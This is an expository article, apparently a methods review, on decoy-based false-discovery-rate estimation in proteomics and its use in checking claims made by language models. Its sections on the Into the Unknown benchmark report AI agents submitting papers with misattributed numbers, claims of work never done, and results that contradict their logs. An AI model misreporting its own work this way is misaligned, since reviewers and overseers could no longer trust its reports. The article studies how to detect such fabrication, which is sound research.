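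Pooling all the decoys gives finer p-values with far fewer decoys, but only if false claims on every subject tend to get similar scores. Lee and colleagues describe a study of a stomach tumour in which this assumption failed because the controls came from two small regions with a different mix of tissue from the rest of the sample. Similarly, decoys about well-studied proteins could be unsuitable for judging claims about obscure ones.

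Competition needs only one decoy per claim, because the researcher counts the winners across all subjects. Lee and colleagues extend competition to groups of unequal size, so a researcher could use three good decoys for one claim and one for another. The FDR may then exceed the chosen limit, but they derive upper bounds on the factor by which it can do so.

### Decoys from the same template

In designs A and B, the decoys don't compete with claims, and the researcher needs the decoy acceptance rate itself. Suppose a verifier accepts none of 200 decoys. If its true acceptance rate were 1.5%, it would reject all 200 about 5% of the time, so the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 1.5%. When the verifier accepts no decoys, this limit is roughly three divided by the number of decoys. Lowering it to 1% therefore takes about 300 decoys, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

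This assumes that the decoys are independent. Researchers often produce them from templates, for instance by putting ten different gene names into the same sentence, and a verifier that sees through one such decoy will probably see through the rest. In an invented example, the 200 decoys come from 20 templates with ten decoys each, and the verdicts within a template have a correlation of 0.5. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent decoys that they are worth:

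200 / (1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5) ≈ 36

The upper limit is then nearly 8%. In design B, if the verifier accepts 74% of the claims and π0 is set to 1, up to 10.7% of the accepted claims could be false, compared with 2.0% for 200 independent decoys.

Writing more decoys from the same templates hardly helps. With this correlation, decoys from 20 templates never provide more information than 40 independent decoys, even if there are thousands from each template. A researcher with time to write 200 decoys should write each one from a different template.

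The correlation can exceed 0.5. In Chen and colleagues' test of brand and generic drug names, new instructions reversed GPT-4o's response for nearly all 50 drugs at once, so the 50 drugs gave little more information than a handful would have.

### Claims from the same answer

False claims can also depend on one another. In proteomics, similar spectra from one peptide may all match the same wrong sequence. In a hypothetical example from He and colleagues, more than 20 spectra do this, and there are no correct matches. Together the matches amount to one coin toss, not 20 separate ones. Half of the time the wrong sequence is a target, so all the matches are targets and there are no decoys. The estimate with the "+1" is then below 5%, although every match is false.

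They tested this on real data by mixing reliably identified spectra with mass-shifted ones, which can only produce wrong matches. In worm data, each wrongly identified peptide had 1.84 spectra on average, and the FDR for spectra clearly exceeded the 5% limit. In human data, the average was 1.05, and the FDR stayed close to the limit. When they counted each peptide only once, the rule with the "+1" worked for both datasets.

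Wen and colleagues call using competition to control the FDR of individual matches "inherently problematic". *PyViscount* (2025) notes that the field tends to prefer estimates for peptides, although in its tests one method based on p-values behaved much the same for individual matches and peptides.

Claims from one answer can be linked in the same way. Suppose a model invents a clinical trial and makes 25 claims about it, including its size, dose and side effects. A verifier that treats the trial as real may choose the model's version of every detail. The researcher would then count 25 winning claims and no decoys, and the estimate would be 1/25, or 4%, even though every claim is false.

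Researchers can group the claims that depend on the same source and enter one claim from each group, which is equivalent to counting each peptide once. This gives an error rate for sources, which may not be the rate that readers want. A researcher who needs a rate for claims can keep them all and allow for a larger random error. In the invented contest with 60 decoy wins, if the false claims came in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.5 between their results, the typical error would rise from 11 claims to 26. The list of 940 claims could then contain about 10 to 110 false ones, or 1% to 12%.

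### What happened with too few decoys

JANUS, the audit procedure in *Measurement Under Selection*, uses decoys to judge patterns in a model's errors rather than to count fabrications. Its decoys are shuffled yes/no descriptions of test questions. An auditor splits the questions into a discovery set and a holdout set. For each description, such as whether a question is long, JANUS compares the model's error rate on questions that fit the description with its error rate on the other questions.

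If *R* of the *L* real descriptions and *D* of the *K* decoys show a difference at least as large as some threshold, then

estimated FDP = (*L*/*K*) × *D* / max(*R*, 1)

JANUS uses the lowest threshold that keeps this estimate at or below 10%. It then confirms a pattern only if the holdout set shows a difference of at least 10 percentage points in the same direction.

The study audited Claude Haiku 4.5 on three sets of questions. One had 160 questions about linked tables, and half of the questions required a longer chain of lookups. The model got 65% of those wrong and 7.5% of the others. JANUS confirmed six patterns on this set, five of which involved the long chains. The other two sets were samples from the public benchmarks MuSiQue and LongBench v2, and JANUS confirmed no patterns on either. Benjamini–Hochberg, also with a 10% limit, gave the same results on all three sets.

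The two methods differed when there was nothing to find. The study shuffled the model's errors among the questions 50,000 times, which removed any real pattern, and recorded how often each method selected something anyway:

| Question set | Descriptions (*L*) | Decoys (*K*) | JANUS, discovery | Benjamini–Hochberg, discovery | JANUS, after holdout | Benjamini–Hochberg, after holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
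| Linked tables | 10 | 200 | 11.0% | 5.4% | 3.3% | 1.4% |
| MuSiQue | 7 | 100 | 9.9% | 6.6% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| LongBench v2 | 41 | 100 | 23.0% | 4.6% | 8.5% | 1.4% |

Every selection in this test is false, so the FDP is 100% whenever a method selects anything, and these percentages are also FDRs. On LongBench v2, the discovery stage's FDR was more than twice its nominal 10% limit. The holdout check brought the FDR below 10%, but it was still about six times Benjamini–Hochberg's.

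This happens because there are so few decoys. With 41 descriptions and 100 decoys, each decoy that passes counts as 0.41 false findings. If four descriptions and one decoy pass, the estimated FDP is 0.41/4, just over 10%. A list of one to four descriptions can therefore meet a 10% limit only if no decoy passes, and then its estimated FDP is zero.

Even if there are no real patterns, the largest of the 141 differences should belong to one of the 41 real descriptions by luck about 29% of the time, and JANUS will then select that description. The simulated rate is somewhat lower, at 23%, perhaps because many of the descriptions overlap.

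With 1,000 decoys, each decoy counts as 0.041 false findings, so a single pattern can pass with up to two decoys, and the estimate no longer jumps from zero to 41%. In a separate run of the simulation, increasing the decoys from 100 to 1,000 cut the share of audits with a false discovery from 22.6% to 9.8%, and the share with a false confirmed pattern from 8.4% to 3.7%. With 41 decoys, 40.4% of the audits had a false discovery.

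JANUS doesn't use the "+1". With 100 decoys, adding it would give a lone pattern with no passing decoys an estimated FDP of 41%, so the pattern would fail. It would need at least 410 decoys to pass with the "+1".

The steps would also be coarse in design B if a researcher wrote only 100 decoys for 1,000 claims. With π0 set to 1, each accepted decoy would stand for ten false claims. If the verifier accepted 740 claims, the estimate could be 0%, 1.4%, 2.7% and so on, but nothing in between.

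More decoys don't make up for a shortage of test questions. The study simulated audits of the same sizes in which one real pattern raised the model's error rate from a baseline of 40%. JANUS confirmed the pattern in at most 1.0% of audits when the increase was five percentage points, and in 3.8% to 9.7% when it was 15 points. To confirm it about 80% of the time, JANUS needed an increase of 36 or 37 points in audits the size of the first two, and 46 or 47 points in audits the size of the LongBench v2 one, which had only 115 questions. The model could therefore have had substantial weaknesses on both public benchmarks that JANUS had little chance of confirming.

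## Decoy rates compared with human judgement

Shuffling a model's errors, as the JANUS study did, shows how often a method reports an effect when none exists. It can't show whether decoys pass as often as a model's own false claims, because that requires people to check real claims by hand. Alfaqeeh and colleagues measured how often their checking program accepts decoys and also had annotators label some of the numbers the program checks, so the two error rates can be compared.

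The papers come from *Into the Unknown*, a benchmark by Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026). Scientists proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. Each AI agent received the original paper with its code and data, ran the follow-up, and submitted a new paper with its own code and logs. The instructions required the numbers in the new papers to be traceable to log entries.

Lee and colleagues attribute most of the integrity failures to claims of work never done, mismatches between the paper and the code, and numbers that contradict the records. The failures are often smaller than these categories suggest. Alfaqeeh and colleagues give typical examples from the judge's notes, such as a paper that reports 400 rounds of training where the logs show 320. The judge marked as failed 52% of the criteria on whether the paper matched the code, but only 1% of those on whether the agent had written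 results directly into the code.

### From a number to a verdict

The program collects every number in a paper that has a decimal point, a percent sign or an exponent, and evaluates those with at least two significant digits. It stores the words around each number or, for a number in a table, the row label, column header and caption. It then collects the numbers in the agent's result files and the names the agent saved them under. It ignores the agent's notes and code, because the agent could have written a number there without getting it from an experiment.

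The first step is value matching. An entry in the files matches a claim if it rounds to the claimed number at the paper's precision, so 0.87487 matches 0.8749.

The second step scores how well the words around the entry fit the words around the claim:

context score = shared words / √(distinct words in both contexts together × words in the claim's context)

In an invented example, the claim has nine words of context, three of which also appear with the entry, and the entry has seven other words. The score is 3/√(16 × 9), or 0.25, which is above the cut-off of 0.12. If several entries match, the program ignores bulk data, such as long lists of raw measurements, and takes the best remaining score.

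A wrong number could still reach the cut-off by chance if the files contain many similar numbers under similar names. The third step therefore tests ten decoys for each claim, which keep the sentence but move the number up or down by 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 units in its last decimal place. For 0.8749, they run from 0.8739 to 0.8759. Each decoy goes through the same matching and scoring, and the program calculates the claim's p-value with the formula for several decoys per claim, using *n* = 10. A number that scores higher than all ten decoys has a p-value of 1/11, or 9.1%. A single tie raises it to 18.2%. The program certifies a claim only if its context score is at least 0.12 and its p-value is at most 10%, so the number must outscore every decoy.

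The p-value calculation excludes an eleventh decoy, which is seven units higher than the claimed number in the last decimal place (0.8756 for a claim of 0.8749). The program's decoy acceptance rate is the share of these held-out decoys that it would certify.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues illustrate the steps with two claims. One paper reported that an entropy rose to 0.8749 bits. Two entries in the agent's files match this number, and the better one is 0.87487, saved as "half_chain_entropy_bits". Its context score is 0.38 and no decoy scores as high, so the program certifies the claim. Another paper gave 0.1000 as the result for an encoder, a component that processes sensor data. This number appears 24 times in the agent's files, so value matching accepts it. But the best-scoring entry is a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, just below the cut-off, so the program doesn't certify the claim.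 The annotators judged the first number traceable and the second misattributed.

### Did the decoy rate predict the real error rate?

The annotators labelled 256 numbers, of which 45 were settings or extraction errors. They found 158 of the other 211 traceable and 53 unsupported. Of the unsupported numbers, 47 were misattributed and 6 did not match any result in the files.

The program certified 85 of the 211 numbers, and 78 of those 85 (92%) were traceable. The other 7 were unsupported, so the program certified 13% of the 53 unsupported numbers but only 1.3% of the held-out decoys, a rate that Alfaqeeh and colleagues measured on 1,351 claims.

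This tenfold gap exaggerates the difference, because the labelled sample deliberately included extra certified claims. They make up 40% of the sample but only about 23% of all claims. Alfaqeeh and colleagues don't correct the 13% for this, but a rough correction is possible from their weighted results for eight papers that they set aside until the rules were final. In those papers, 95% of certified claims were traceable, the program certified 23% of all claims, and it certified 34% of the traceable ones. The following calculation, which is not in their paper, applies these figures to 10,000 claims:

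1. The program certifies 2,300 claims.
2. Of these, 95% (2,185) are traceable and 115 are unsupported.
3. The 2,185 are 34% of all traceable claims, so there are about 6,430 traceable claims and 3,570 unsupported ones.
4. The program has accepted 115 of the 3,570 unsupported claims, or 3.2%.

The corrected rate is about two and a half times the decoy acceptance rate. It is very uncertain, because only 29 of the labelled claims from those eight papers were certified, and only two of those were unsupported. The 95% interval for the traceable share of certified claims runs from 85% to 100%. If the other two figures are held fixed, that interval implies an acceptance rate for unsupported claims of anywhere from zero to about 8%, so the decoy rate could have been right.

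The simpler versions of the program give a clearer picture. The table compares the decoys that each version accepts with the unsupported numbers that it accepts, calculated from the published counts:

| Rule | Decoys accepted | Unsupported numbers accepted (of 53) |
|---|---|---|
| The number appears anywhere in the files | 87.4% | 50 (94%) |
| The same, without bulk data | 71.7% | 48 (91%) |
| Context score, without bulk data | 18.9% | 8 (15%) |
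| Ten-decoy test, without a score cut-off | 3.8% | 16 (30%) |
| Context score and ten-decoy test | 1.3% | 7 (13%) |

The right-hand column doesn't correct for the extra certified claims, so its lower figures are overestimates, but every row uses the same labels. The two rates are fairly close for the first three rules, but the decoy rate is far too low for the two that include the ten-decoy test. Without a score cut-off, the ten-decoy test accepts far fewer decoys than the context score does, but it accepts twice as many unsupported numbers.

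This is partly a result of the design. The held-out decoy is the same kind of false number as the ten in the test. If it is no more likely than the others to score best, its chance of beating all ten is at most one in eleven, or 9.1%. That limit holds regardless of how many errors the papers contain or what kind they are. Holding a decoy out of the test therefore doesn't make it a fair measure of the test if it is made the same way as the others.

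A variant that compared meanings instead of exact words had the same problem. Alfaqeeh and colleagues tried it with and without the ten-decoy test on 129 labelled numbers, 35 of which were unsupported. Without the test, it accepted 4.7% of decoys and one unsupported number. With the test, it accepted 3.3% of decoys but 14 unsupported numbers, so choosing the version with the lower decoy rate would have meant choosing the worse one. The version with the test must have used a lower score cut-off, because it certified more claims in total.

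In the earlier invented example, only 5% of random numbers happened to appear in an agent's files. The actual rate for decoys, given in the first row of the table, was 87%, because the real files contain so many numbers.

### An estimate that came out nearly right

The design B formula uses the decoy rate to estimate the share of certified claims that are false. With π0 set to 1, it gives 1.3%/23%, or 5.7%. This estimate looks very accurate, since the annotators' labels for the eight papers give a weighted figure of 5%.

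The estimate is close to the annotators' figure only because two errors nearly cancel. Setting π0 to 1 treats every claim as unsupported, when the real share is about 36%, and the decoy rate is probably too low by a factor of about two and a half. Correcting only the first error would lower the estimate to 2.0%. Using the upper limit on π0 from the rejected claims should be the cautious choice, but it gives 4.4%, slightly below the annotators' figure. There are too few labels to show that the limit failed.

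A different set of papers could easily upset this balance. If 80% of the claims were unsupported and the decoy rate were still two and a half times too low, setting π0 to 1 would no longer compensate for the underestimate.

### Why nearby numbers don't represent misattributed ones

A nearby decoy shows how often a wrong number coincidentally matches an entry with a suitable name. But misattributed numbers usually match because the agent took them from a real result that resembles the one described.

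A misattributed number can match the files better than its decoys for the same reason that a correct one does. One paper gave the relative error of a new method as 0.045, but the closest source in the files was 0.0453, the standard deviation of that error in a different run. Another paper reported a fidelity of 0.9992 for its proposed method, but that value came from the baseline run. A name such as "final_fid" can fit the sentence well even though the run is wrong, while decoys such as 0.9990 and 0.9994 may match nothing relevant.

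A few of the errors did look like coincidences. One paper reported that its method multiplied the number of operations in a quantum circuit by 1.57, but the matching entry recorded that a step took 1.57 seconds. Nearby decoys represent this kind of match well, but such matches were rare in the labelled sample.

Most of the reduction in misattribution comes from the context score. Once the program ignores bulk data, adding the score raises the traceable share of accepted claims from 77% to 92%. Adding the ten-decoy test as well removes 17 traceable claims and only one unsupported claim, so the share stays at 92% (78 of 85 claims, compared with 95 of 103 without the test).

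Alfaqeeh and colleagues keep the test anyway, because it cuts the decoy acceptance rate from 18.9% to 1.3%. They argue that a program that certifies numbers shouldn't certify values that don't exist, and that coincidental matches would matter most if an agent invented its results. Users who care only about misattribution can drop the test and certify more claims. Keeping the test seems reasonable, but the annotators found only six numbers without a source, too few to show how well it rejects invented ones.

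Proteomics has a similar problem with phosphorylation, the attachment of a phosphate group to an amino acid in a protein. A laboratory may identify the right peptide but place the phosphate on the wrong amino acid. An ordinary decoy peptide doesn't represent this error, because the peptide itself is correct. *Computational phosphoproteomics* describes a separate measure, the false localization rate, and calls the choice of suitable decoys the key hurdle in estimating it. Ramsbottom, Prakash and colleagues (2022), in *Method for Independent Estimation of the False Localization Rate for Phosphoproteomics*, use a decoy amino acid that can't carry the phosphate, so any phosphate the software places there must be in the wrong location.

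The equivalent for an agent's paper is the decoy suggested earlier, a real number copied from a different run. The share of these decoys that a program accepts would show how well it distinguishes between runs.

Decoys of this kind would also be useful for testing an LLM verifier. Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5.5 as a verifier, and it recognised 95% of the traceable numbers but also accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed ones. Distinguishing it from a stricter verifier would require decoys that are wrong for the same reason as those 19.

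### False limits in mechanics answers

A second study from October 2026 used decoys to test a rule for reading model answers. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, gave models engineering problems about steel beams and spinning disks. In some, the stated load or speed was higher than the beam or disk could withstand. Models often reported these problems as "solved", and some did so in replies that also said the limit had been exceeded.

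Yang and Wang used a text rule to count these contradictory replies. It searches for a sentence that contains a term such as "collapse" or "burst" and a number that is within 2% of the true limit and below the stated load or speed. If that sentence or the next also calls the load impossible or compares it with the limit, the rule classifies the reply as stating the violation.

A number could fall within 2% of the limit by chance, so Yang and Wang replaced the true limit with false ones, 2% or 5% higher or lower, and reran the rule on the same replies. With the true limit, the rule found a statement of the violation in 52 of 186 replies about beams, and with the false limits it found none. The looser test, which only requires the reply to give the limit, had 76 hits with the true limit and one with a false limit. An earlier version of the rule had matched one of the false limits in 10 of the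 186 replies, so the decoys could reveal a poorly designed rule.

Yang and Wang then had another model, GPT-6.1-Sol, read a sample of replies without seeing the rule's verdicts. The rule had classified 38 of the sampled replies about beams and disks as stating the violation. GPT-6.1-Sol agreed on all 38, but in six of them it chose a different number as the limit. The two therefore agreed fully on 32 replies (84%), below the 85% that Yang and Wang had required in advance.

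In all six disagreements, the reply gave two limits, based on different assumptions about the beam's strength at its middle support. In one, the stated load factor was 1.892. The model put collapse at 1.914, or at 1.837 if the weaker section governed. The rule counted 1.837 as the limit, while GPT-6.1-Sol chose 1.914. As with the agents' papers, the decoys ruled out coincidence, and the remaining doubt was about what a real number referred to. This comparison is weaker evidence than the annotators' labels because no human checked the verdicts of either the rule or GPT-6.1-Sol.

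### Numbers that the program doesn't certify

The decoy acceptance rate gives no information about the claims that the program does not certify, most of which are traceable. In the calculation with 10,000 claims, counting all 7,700 uncertified claims as false would give an error rate of 77% instead of about 36%.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues looked into 37 traceable numbers that the program had failed to certify:

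- For 13, it had found the right entry, which beat every decoy, but the context score was slightly too low. This typically happened when a sentence reported several results at once.
- For 18, a different entry had the best score, often a line in a log or one with a vague name.
- For 6, the context fitted, but neighbouring decoys fitted equally well.

The last group shows a weakness of nearby decoys. If an agent runs a simulation at many slightly different settings, its files may contain 0.8747, 0.8749 and 0.8751 under almost identical names. A decoy of 0.8751 is then a real result from the next setting, so the correct number can't match the files better than the decoy does.

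A number missing from the files isn't necessarily fabricated. Some of the six numbers the annotators couldn't find came from earlier publications, and the agents had apparently calculated others while writing and never saved them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that the files alone don't justify calling any of the six fabricated.

Differences between agents need similar care. The program certified an average of 76% of the numbers in GPT-6-Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6-Sol's, but only 8 to 17% for each of the other seven agents. Alfaqeeh and colleagues attribute the gap to how traceable the numbers are, since the program certified about half of the labelled traceable numbers both for GPT-5.6-Sol and for the other agents combined. But at that rate, it couldn't have certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6-Astra's papers, even if all of them were traceable. It must have recognised a larger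 share of the traceable numbers in those papers, so part of the gap probably reflects clearer file names or simpler sentences.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend having an LLM sort the uncertified numbers before a human reviews them. Among the labelled numbers they hadn't used for tuning, the program and Claude Opus 5.5 both accepted 52, of which 51 were traceable. When the program didn't certify a number but Claude called it traceable, Claude was right 80% of the time.

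## Systems that treat decoys and real claims differently

The program that Alfaqeeh and colleagues built used nearby decoys as part of its test, which made it much stricter with decoys than with the agents' real errors. Proteomics has the same problem. Danilova, Voronkova and colleagues (2022) argue in *Bias in False Discovery Rate Estimation in Mass-Spectrometry-Based Peptide Identification* that even popular methods often violate the equal-chance assumption. This can happen even if the software has no record of which candidates are decoys, as long as it uses information that differs between decoys and false targets.

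### A tool that doubles its results

Gupta, Bandeira and colleagues (2011), in *Target-Decoy Approach and False Discovery Rate*, made this point with a deliberately absurd search tool called T+. It adds a step to any ordinary search tool:

1. The ordinary tool searches the combined database and lists the peptides it has identified, with their scores.
2. For each peptide on the list, T+ takes another peptide from the same protein, such as one that overlaps the first.
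3. T+ assigns this extra peptide to an arbitrary unidentified spectrum of the right mass and gives it the same score as the first peptide.

Each identification, whether target or decoy, therefore comes with a bogus one. In the invented example where a laboratory accepted 5,000 targets and 50 decoys, T+ would report 10,000 targets and 100 decoys. The estimated FDR would still be 1%, but just over half of the accepted targets would be false.

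T+ puts bogus peptides wherever the ordinary tool has already found something, without checking which proteins are decoys. Because that tool found 100 targets for every decoy, the bogus peptides land on targets 100 times as often as on decoys. The estimate assumes that they land on each equally often.

Gupta and colleagues also describe a less obvious version, which gives the extra peptide to the unidentified spectrum that fits it best. They knew of no test that could detect such a flaw without access to the tool's source code.

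A verifier of scientific claims would work much like T+ if it checked only that a cited paper exists, then accepted every claim the model attributed to that paper. Suppose a model makes two claims about each real paper it cites, one correct and one misattributed, and the decoys cite invented papers. The verifier would reject every decoy, so the estimated FDR would be zero even though half of the accepted claims were false.

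### Two-pass searches and neighbouring claims

X!Tandem, a popular search engine, often searches in two passes. The first pass removes many proteins from the combined database, and the second searches the rest. Gupta and colleagues point out that the first pass often removes more decoys than targets, because some target proteins are in the sample.

In a hypothetical example, the first pass keeps 1,800 target proteins and 200 decoy proteins of similar length. A false match in the second pass is then nine times as likely to involve a target as a decoy. If the laboratory accepts 5,000 target matches and 50 decoy matches, the estimated FDR is 1%, but about 450 of the target matches, or 9%, are false.

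X!Tandem doesn't have this problem when it searches in a single pass, but it is slower. Gupta and colleagues note that a 2007 study used decoys to compare four search tools, and that X!Tandem was one of the two that performed best. Such comparisons favor tools that violate the assumption, and T+ would outscore any tool that satisfies it. A researcher who chooses between verifiers by their decoy acceptance rates could likewise end up choosing one that violates the assumption.

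The first version of Percolator, a program that rescores matches after the search, had a related flaw. The other peptides identified in a protein are a useful clue, since a protein that is really in the sample often yields several. But unlike a decoy, a false target can share a protein with correct matches. According to Gupta and colleagues, Percolator's developers noticed the problem shortly after publication and corrected it. *Two-dimensional target decoy strategy for shotgun proteomics* (Bern and Kil, 2011) proposes a way to use protein identity without biasing the estimate.

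A verifier that reads a whole answer has a similar clue. Suppose a model describes a real clinical trial correctly, except that it makes up a dose of 50 mg and mentions it twice. A decoy that changes the first mention to 70 mg contradicts the second, while the original 50 mg claim is consistent with it. The verifier can then reject the decoy without any information about the trial. This is conjecture, as no study appears to have measured how much neighbouring claims affect a decoy count.

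Showing the verifier each pair of claims without the rest of the answer would remove the clue. But a sentence such as "this halved the risk" makes no sense by itself, so someone would first have to rewrite it. The alternative is to change every mention of the dose in the decoy's version of the answer, which is harder when other claims depend on the dose.

Two-pass checking is also tempting with language models, because a verifier that uses little compute can discard unlikely claims before one that uses more examines the rest. In design C, a researcher could prevent the imbalance by keeping or discarding each claim together with its decoy. The rule would have to treat the two alike, for instance by keeping a pair if either member scores above a set threshold.

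### Exact probabilities instead of decoys

Gupta and colleagues argue that laboratories don't need decoys if they can calculate how likely each match is to arise by chance. That likelihood is the probability *p* that a random peptide would score at least as high against the same spectrum. Scoring every possible peptide of the right mass would give *p* but take far too long. Faster algorithms can calculate *p* exactly for some simple scores, which multiply numbers representing the spectrum by numbers representing the peptide and add up the results.

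If a search compares the spectrum with *N* independent random peptides, the probability that at least one scores that high is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If *p* is one in a billion and there are 100,000 peptides, this is about 0.01%. Gupta and colleagues use such probabilities to calculate how many decoys would pass on average over all possible decoy databases. The result doesn't depend on which decoys a laboratory generated, and the method works even for a small set of spectra. The probabilities also help when a discovery depends on a single match, because *p* can vary by ten orders of magnitude between matches in a typical search.

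There is a precedent in genetics, where researchers once used decoy databases to judge whether two sequences were related. They stopped when a program called BLAST made it possible to calculate p-values. Gupta and colleagues add that geneticists then resisted more elaborate scores, which might have worked better but would have made p-values hard to calculate.

Nothing equivalent seems to exist for free text. A researcher needs the probability that a false claim would pass the verifier, which requires knowing what false claims are possible and how often each occurs. The probability a language model assigns to a sentence is only the probability that the model would write it. An LLM verifier is also too complex for the shortcuts that work with simple scores.

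When only a small part of a claim can vary, the chance that a random alternative would score as high as the claim can be calculated exactly. For a value such as 0.8749, a program could score all 10,000 values from 0.0000 to 0.9999, instead of the ten neighbours that Alfaqeeh and colleagues used. If 40 of them scored at least as high as the claimed value, a random number would have exactly a 0.4% chance of scoring that high. But a number taken from the wrong run isn't random, so this probability would be as misleading about misattributed claims as nearby decoys are.

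### Training on decoys and then counting them

Percolator also uses decoys as examples of false matches to train a classifier. The classifier learns to combine several features of a match, such as the length of the peptide and the electric charge, into a better score. In any one dataset, however, some features differ between decoys and targets by chance. The classifier learns these chance differences too and scores the decoys lower than the false targets, so counting the same decoys afterwards underestimates the errors.

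Granholm and colleagues showed this with 100 simulated datasets, each containing 2,500 targets and 2,500 decoys with 50 random features. They greatly increased one feature for 1,000 of the targets to represent correct matches. At an FDR of 1%, a sound method should report about 1,010 matches. When Percolator trained on the same matches it later scored, it reported too many, and its error estimates were inaccurate.

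Cross-validation brought the results close to the ideal. Percolator divides the spectra into three parts and scores each part with a classifier trained on the other two. It then puts the scores on a common scale and counts the decoys. An earlier version used separate sets of decoys for training and counting, but Percolator's developers dropped this approach because the targets were still used for both.

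Cross-validation can't correct for a feature that systematically differs between decoys and false targets. Granholm and colleagues give the example of the number of spectra that match the same peptide. The difference is slight, but it appears in all three parts of the data, so the classifier can learn it from any two and apply it to the third.

Dividing the data by spectrum causes another problem, because some spectra from a peptide can end up in the training data and others in the part to be scored. Freestone, Noble and Keich (2024) point this out in *Re-investigating the correctness of decoy-based false discovery rate control in proteomics*. They tested Percolator with known false sequences hidden in the database, and the estimated FDR was mostly above the limit. The excess was much smaller when they analysed the experiment's nine runs separately, which supports their explanation because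 each analysis had fewer repeated peptides.

A method called RESET avoids dividing the data in this way. Freestone, Noble and Keich (2024), in *A semi-supervised framework for diverse multiple hypothesis testing scenarios*, describe the steps:

1. Run the usual competition, and assign each winning decoy at random to a training set or a counting set.
2. Mix the counting decoys with the winning targets, without labels.
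3. Train a classifier to separate the training decoys from this mixture, and use it to rescore everything.
4. Discard the training decoys, reveal the labels in the mixture, and count each remaining decoy twice.

The doubling follows from the coin toss. A false target wins half of the time. Its decoy wins and goes into the training set a quarter of the time, and wins and goes into the counting set the remaining quarter. The mixture should therefore contain two false targets for every decoy. Because the decoys in the mixture aren't labeled as decoys for the classifier, it can't learn their accidental features.

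RESET's guarantee still depends on a version of the equal-chance assumption. Each false target must have been as likely to win as to lose, even given the scores and features of every winner. A feature that reveals decoys breaks this condition.

In the invented contest with 940 winning claims and 60 winning decoys, about 30 decoys would be left to count. With the "+1", the estimate would be 2 × 31/940, or 6.6%, and its typical random error would rise from about 11 claims to about 13. The loss seems small in practice. In *How to Train a Postprocessor for Tandem Mass Spectrometry Proteomics Database Search*, Freestone, Käll and colleagues (2025) combined RESET with Percolator and typically found only marginally fewer peptides than with Percolator alone. Other researchers have begun to use the combination, and *FastSpel*, which presents a method for predicting spectra, says this is because Percolator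 may fail to control the FDR.

A researcher can make the same mistake with an LLM verifier without training a classifier. If they rewrite the verifier's instructions until it rejects the decoys, they fit it to those decoys, and counting the same decoys afterwards would make the estimate of fabricated claims too low. The decoys for the final count should stay unused until the instructions are final. They should also come from different sources and templates than the decoys used to revise the instructions, because two decoys about the same invented trial are as closely related as two spectra from one peptide.

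### Decoys with a recognisable style

A verifier can also reject decoys because of how they are written. *Inflated Excellence or True Performance* (2025), which tests models on medical diagnosis, includes instructions for generating pairs of false and true statements about symptoms. The false statements should imitate popular science articles, with a confident tone, invented authorities and connecting words such as "therefore". The true ones should be concise corrections, so a program could probably separate the two by length alone.

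The study doesn't use these statements to count errors, and they may suit its own purpose well, but they would be far too easy to spot as decoys. The same model should therefore rewrite both the claims and the decoys in one style. A researcher could then test whether a simple program can still tell them apart by features such as length, punctuation and common words. The decoys need more work if it can, and even if it can't, an LLM may still detect a difference that the program missed.

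*A Distribution-Free Framework for Rewrite-Based Human-text Detection via Knockoff Filtering* (Liu, June 2026) applies the knockoff method to finding human-written texts in a mixed collection. A false discovery is an AI-written text selected by mistake. An LLM rewrites every text, and a scoring method compares each original with its rewrite. Rewriting a human text makes it more like LLM output. An AI-written text is already LLM output, so its original and rewrite should be equally likely to score higher.

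The proof requires a symmetry condition. If *s* is the signed difference between an AI-written text and its rewrite, then for every positive number *a*,

P(*s* > *a*) = P(*s* < −*a*)

Liu shows that the condition holds if swapping an AI-written text with its rewrite does not change the probability of the pair. No real rewriting model meets this requirement exactly, as Liu acknowledges, so the guarantee does not strictly apply. Liu therefore measured how often *s* was positive for AI-written texts. The share was close to 50% for a score based on the probability a language model assigns to the text, about 47% for a method called ImBD, and about 30% for another called L2D.

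Liu also corrected the scores by subtracting the average value of *s* for AI-written texts on other subjects. With a limit of 20%, the FDR of ImBD and L2D then ranged from 16% to 28%. This correction, like the proposed test on claims about invented subjects, is unreliable if the bias varies between subjects.

The estimate depends on the contests above the threshold, so an even split overall wouldn't be enough either. Suppose false claims win 50 of 100 contests, including 16 of the 20 with the widest margins. A researcher who keeps only those 20 winners would count four decoys when there were 16 false claims. Liu checks for this with a second test, which compares the whole distribution of *s* with its mirror image.

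Liu also found that when the model that had written the rewrites calculated the probabilities of the texts, the scores of AI-written texts became strongly lopsided, so Liu used a smaller model for the calculation. The lopsided scores suggest that the model that writes the decoys shouldn't also be the verifier.

### Decoys that stop being unknown

In design A, developers could train a model to decline questions about invented names. The earlier hypothetical model had learned about only 200 of 1,000 real species and guessed 30% of the time about the others. If this training cut its answer rate on invented species to 3% but left its other guesses unchanged, it would still answer 440 of the 1,000 questions about real species. A researcher who assumed that it guessed only 3% of the time would conclude that it had learned about 42% of the species and that 3.9% of its answers were fabricated. The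 actual fabricated share would still be 54.5%.

No study appears to have shown that training has had this effect, so this too is conjecture. Fan and colleagues found that models guess more readily about obscure real works than about invented ones, which would fit the conjecture, but the models may simply have learned a little about the real works.

Published decoys can also enter the training data of later models. A verifier trained on decoys labeled as false may learn to reject them, which would make the estimate too low. If the decoys are unlabeled, the verifier may learn them as facts, and the estimate would be too high.

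*Gaperon* (2025), which describes a suite of English and French language models, reports deliberately adding 130 entries of entirely fabricated knowledge to the training data. It left the effects to future studies of misinformation and fact-checking, so it provides no acceptance rates. *Gaperon* also found that filters for high-quality training text can unintentionally let in more benchmark questions, and well-written decoys might pass such filters too. There seems to be no documented case of a set of decoys leaking by accident and changing an error estimate.

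There is better evidence that invented terms can come to look real. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania to show students where chatbots get their information. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, her team began publishing about it in early 2024, in two blog posts and two preprints. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", and at least one preprint stated, "This entire paper is made up". By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini was attributing it to blue light.

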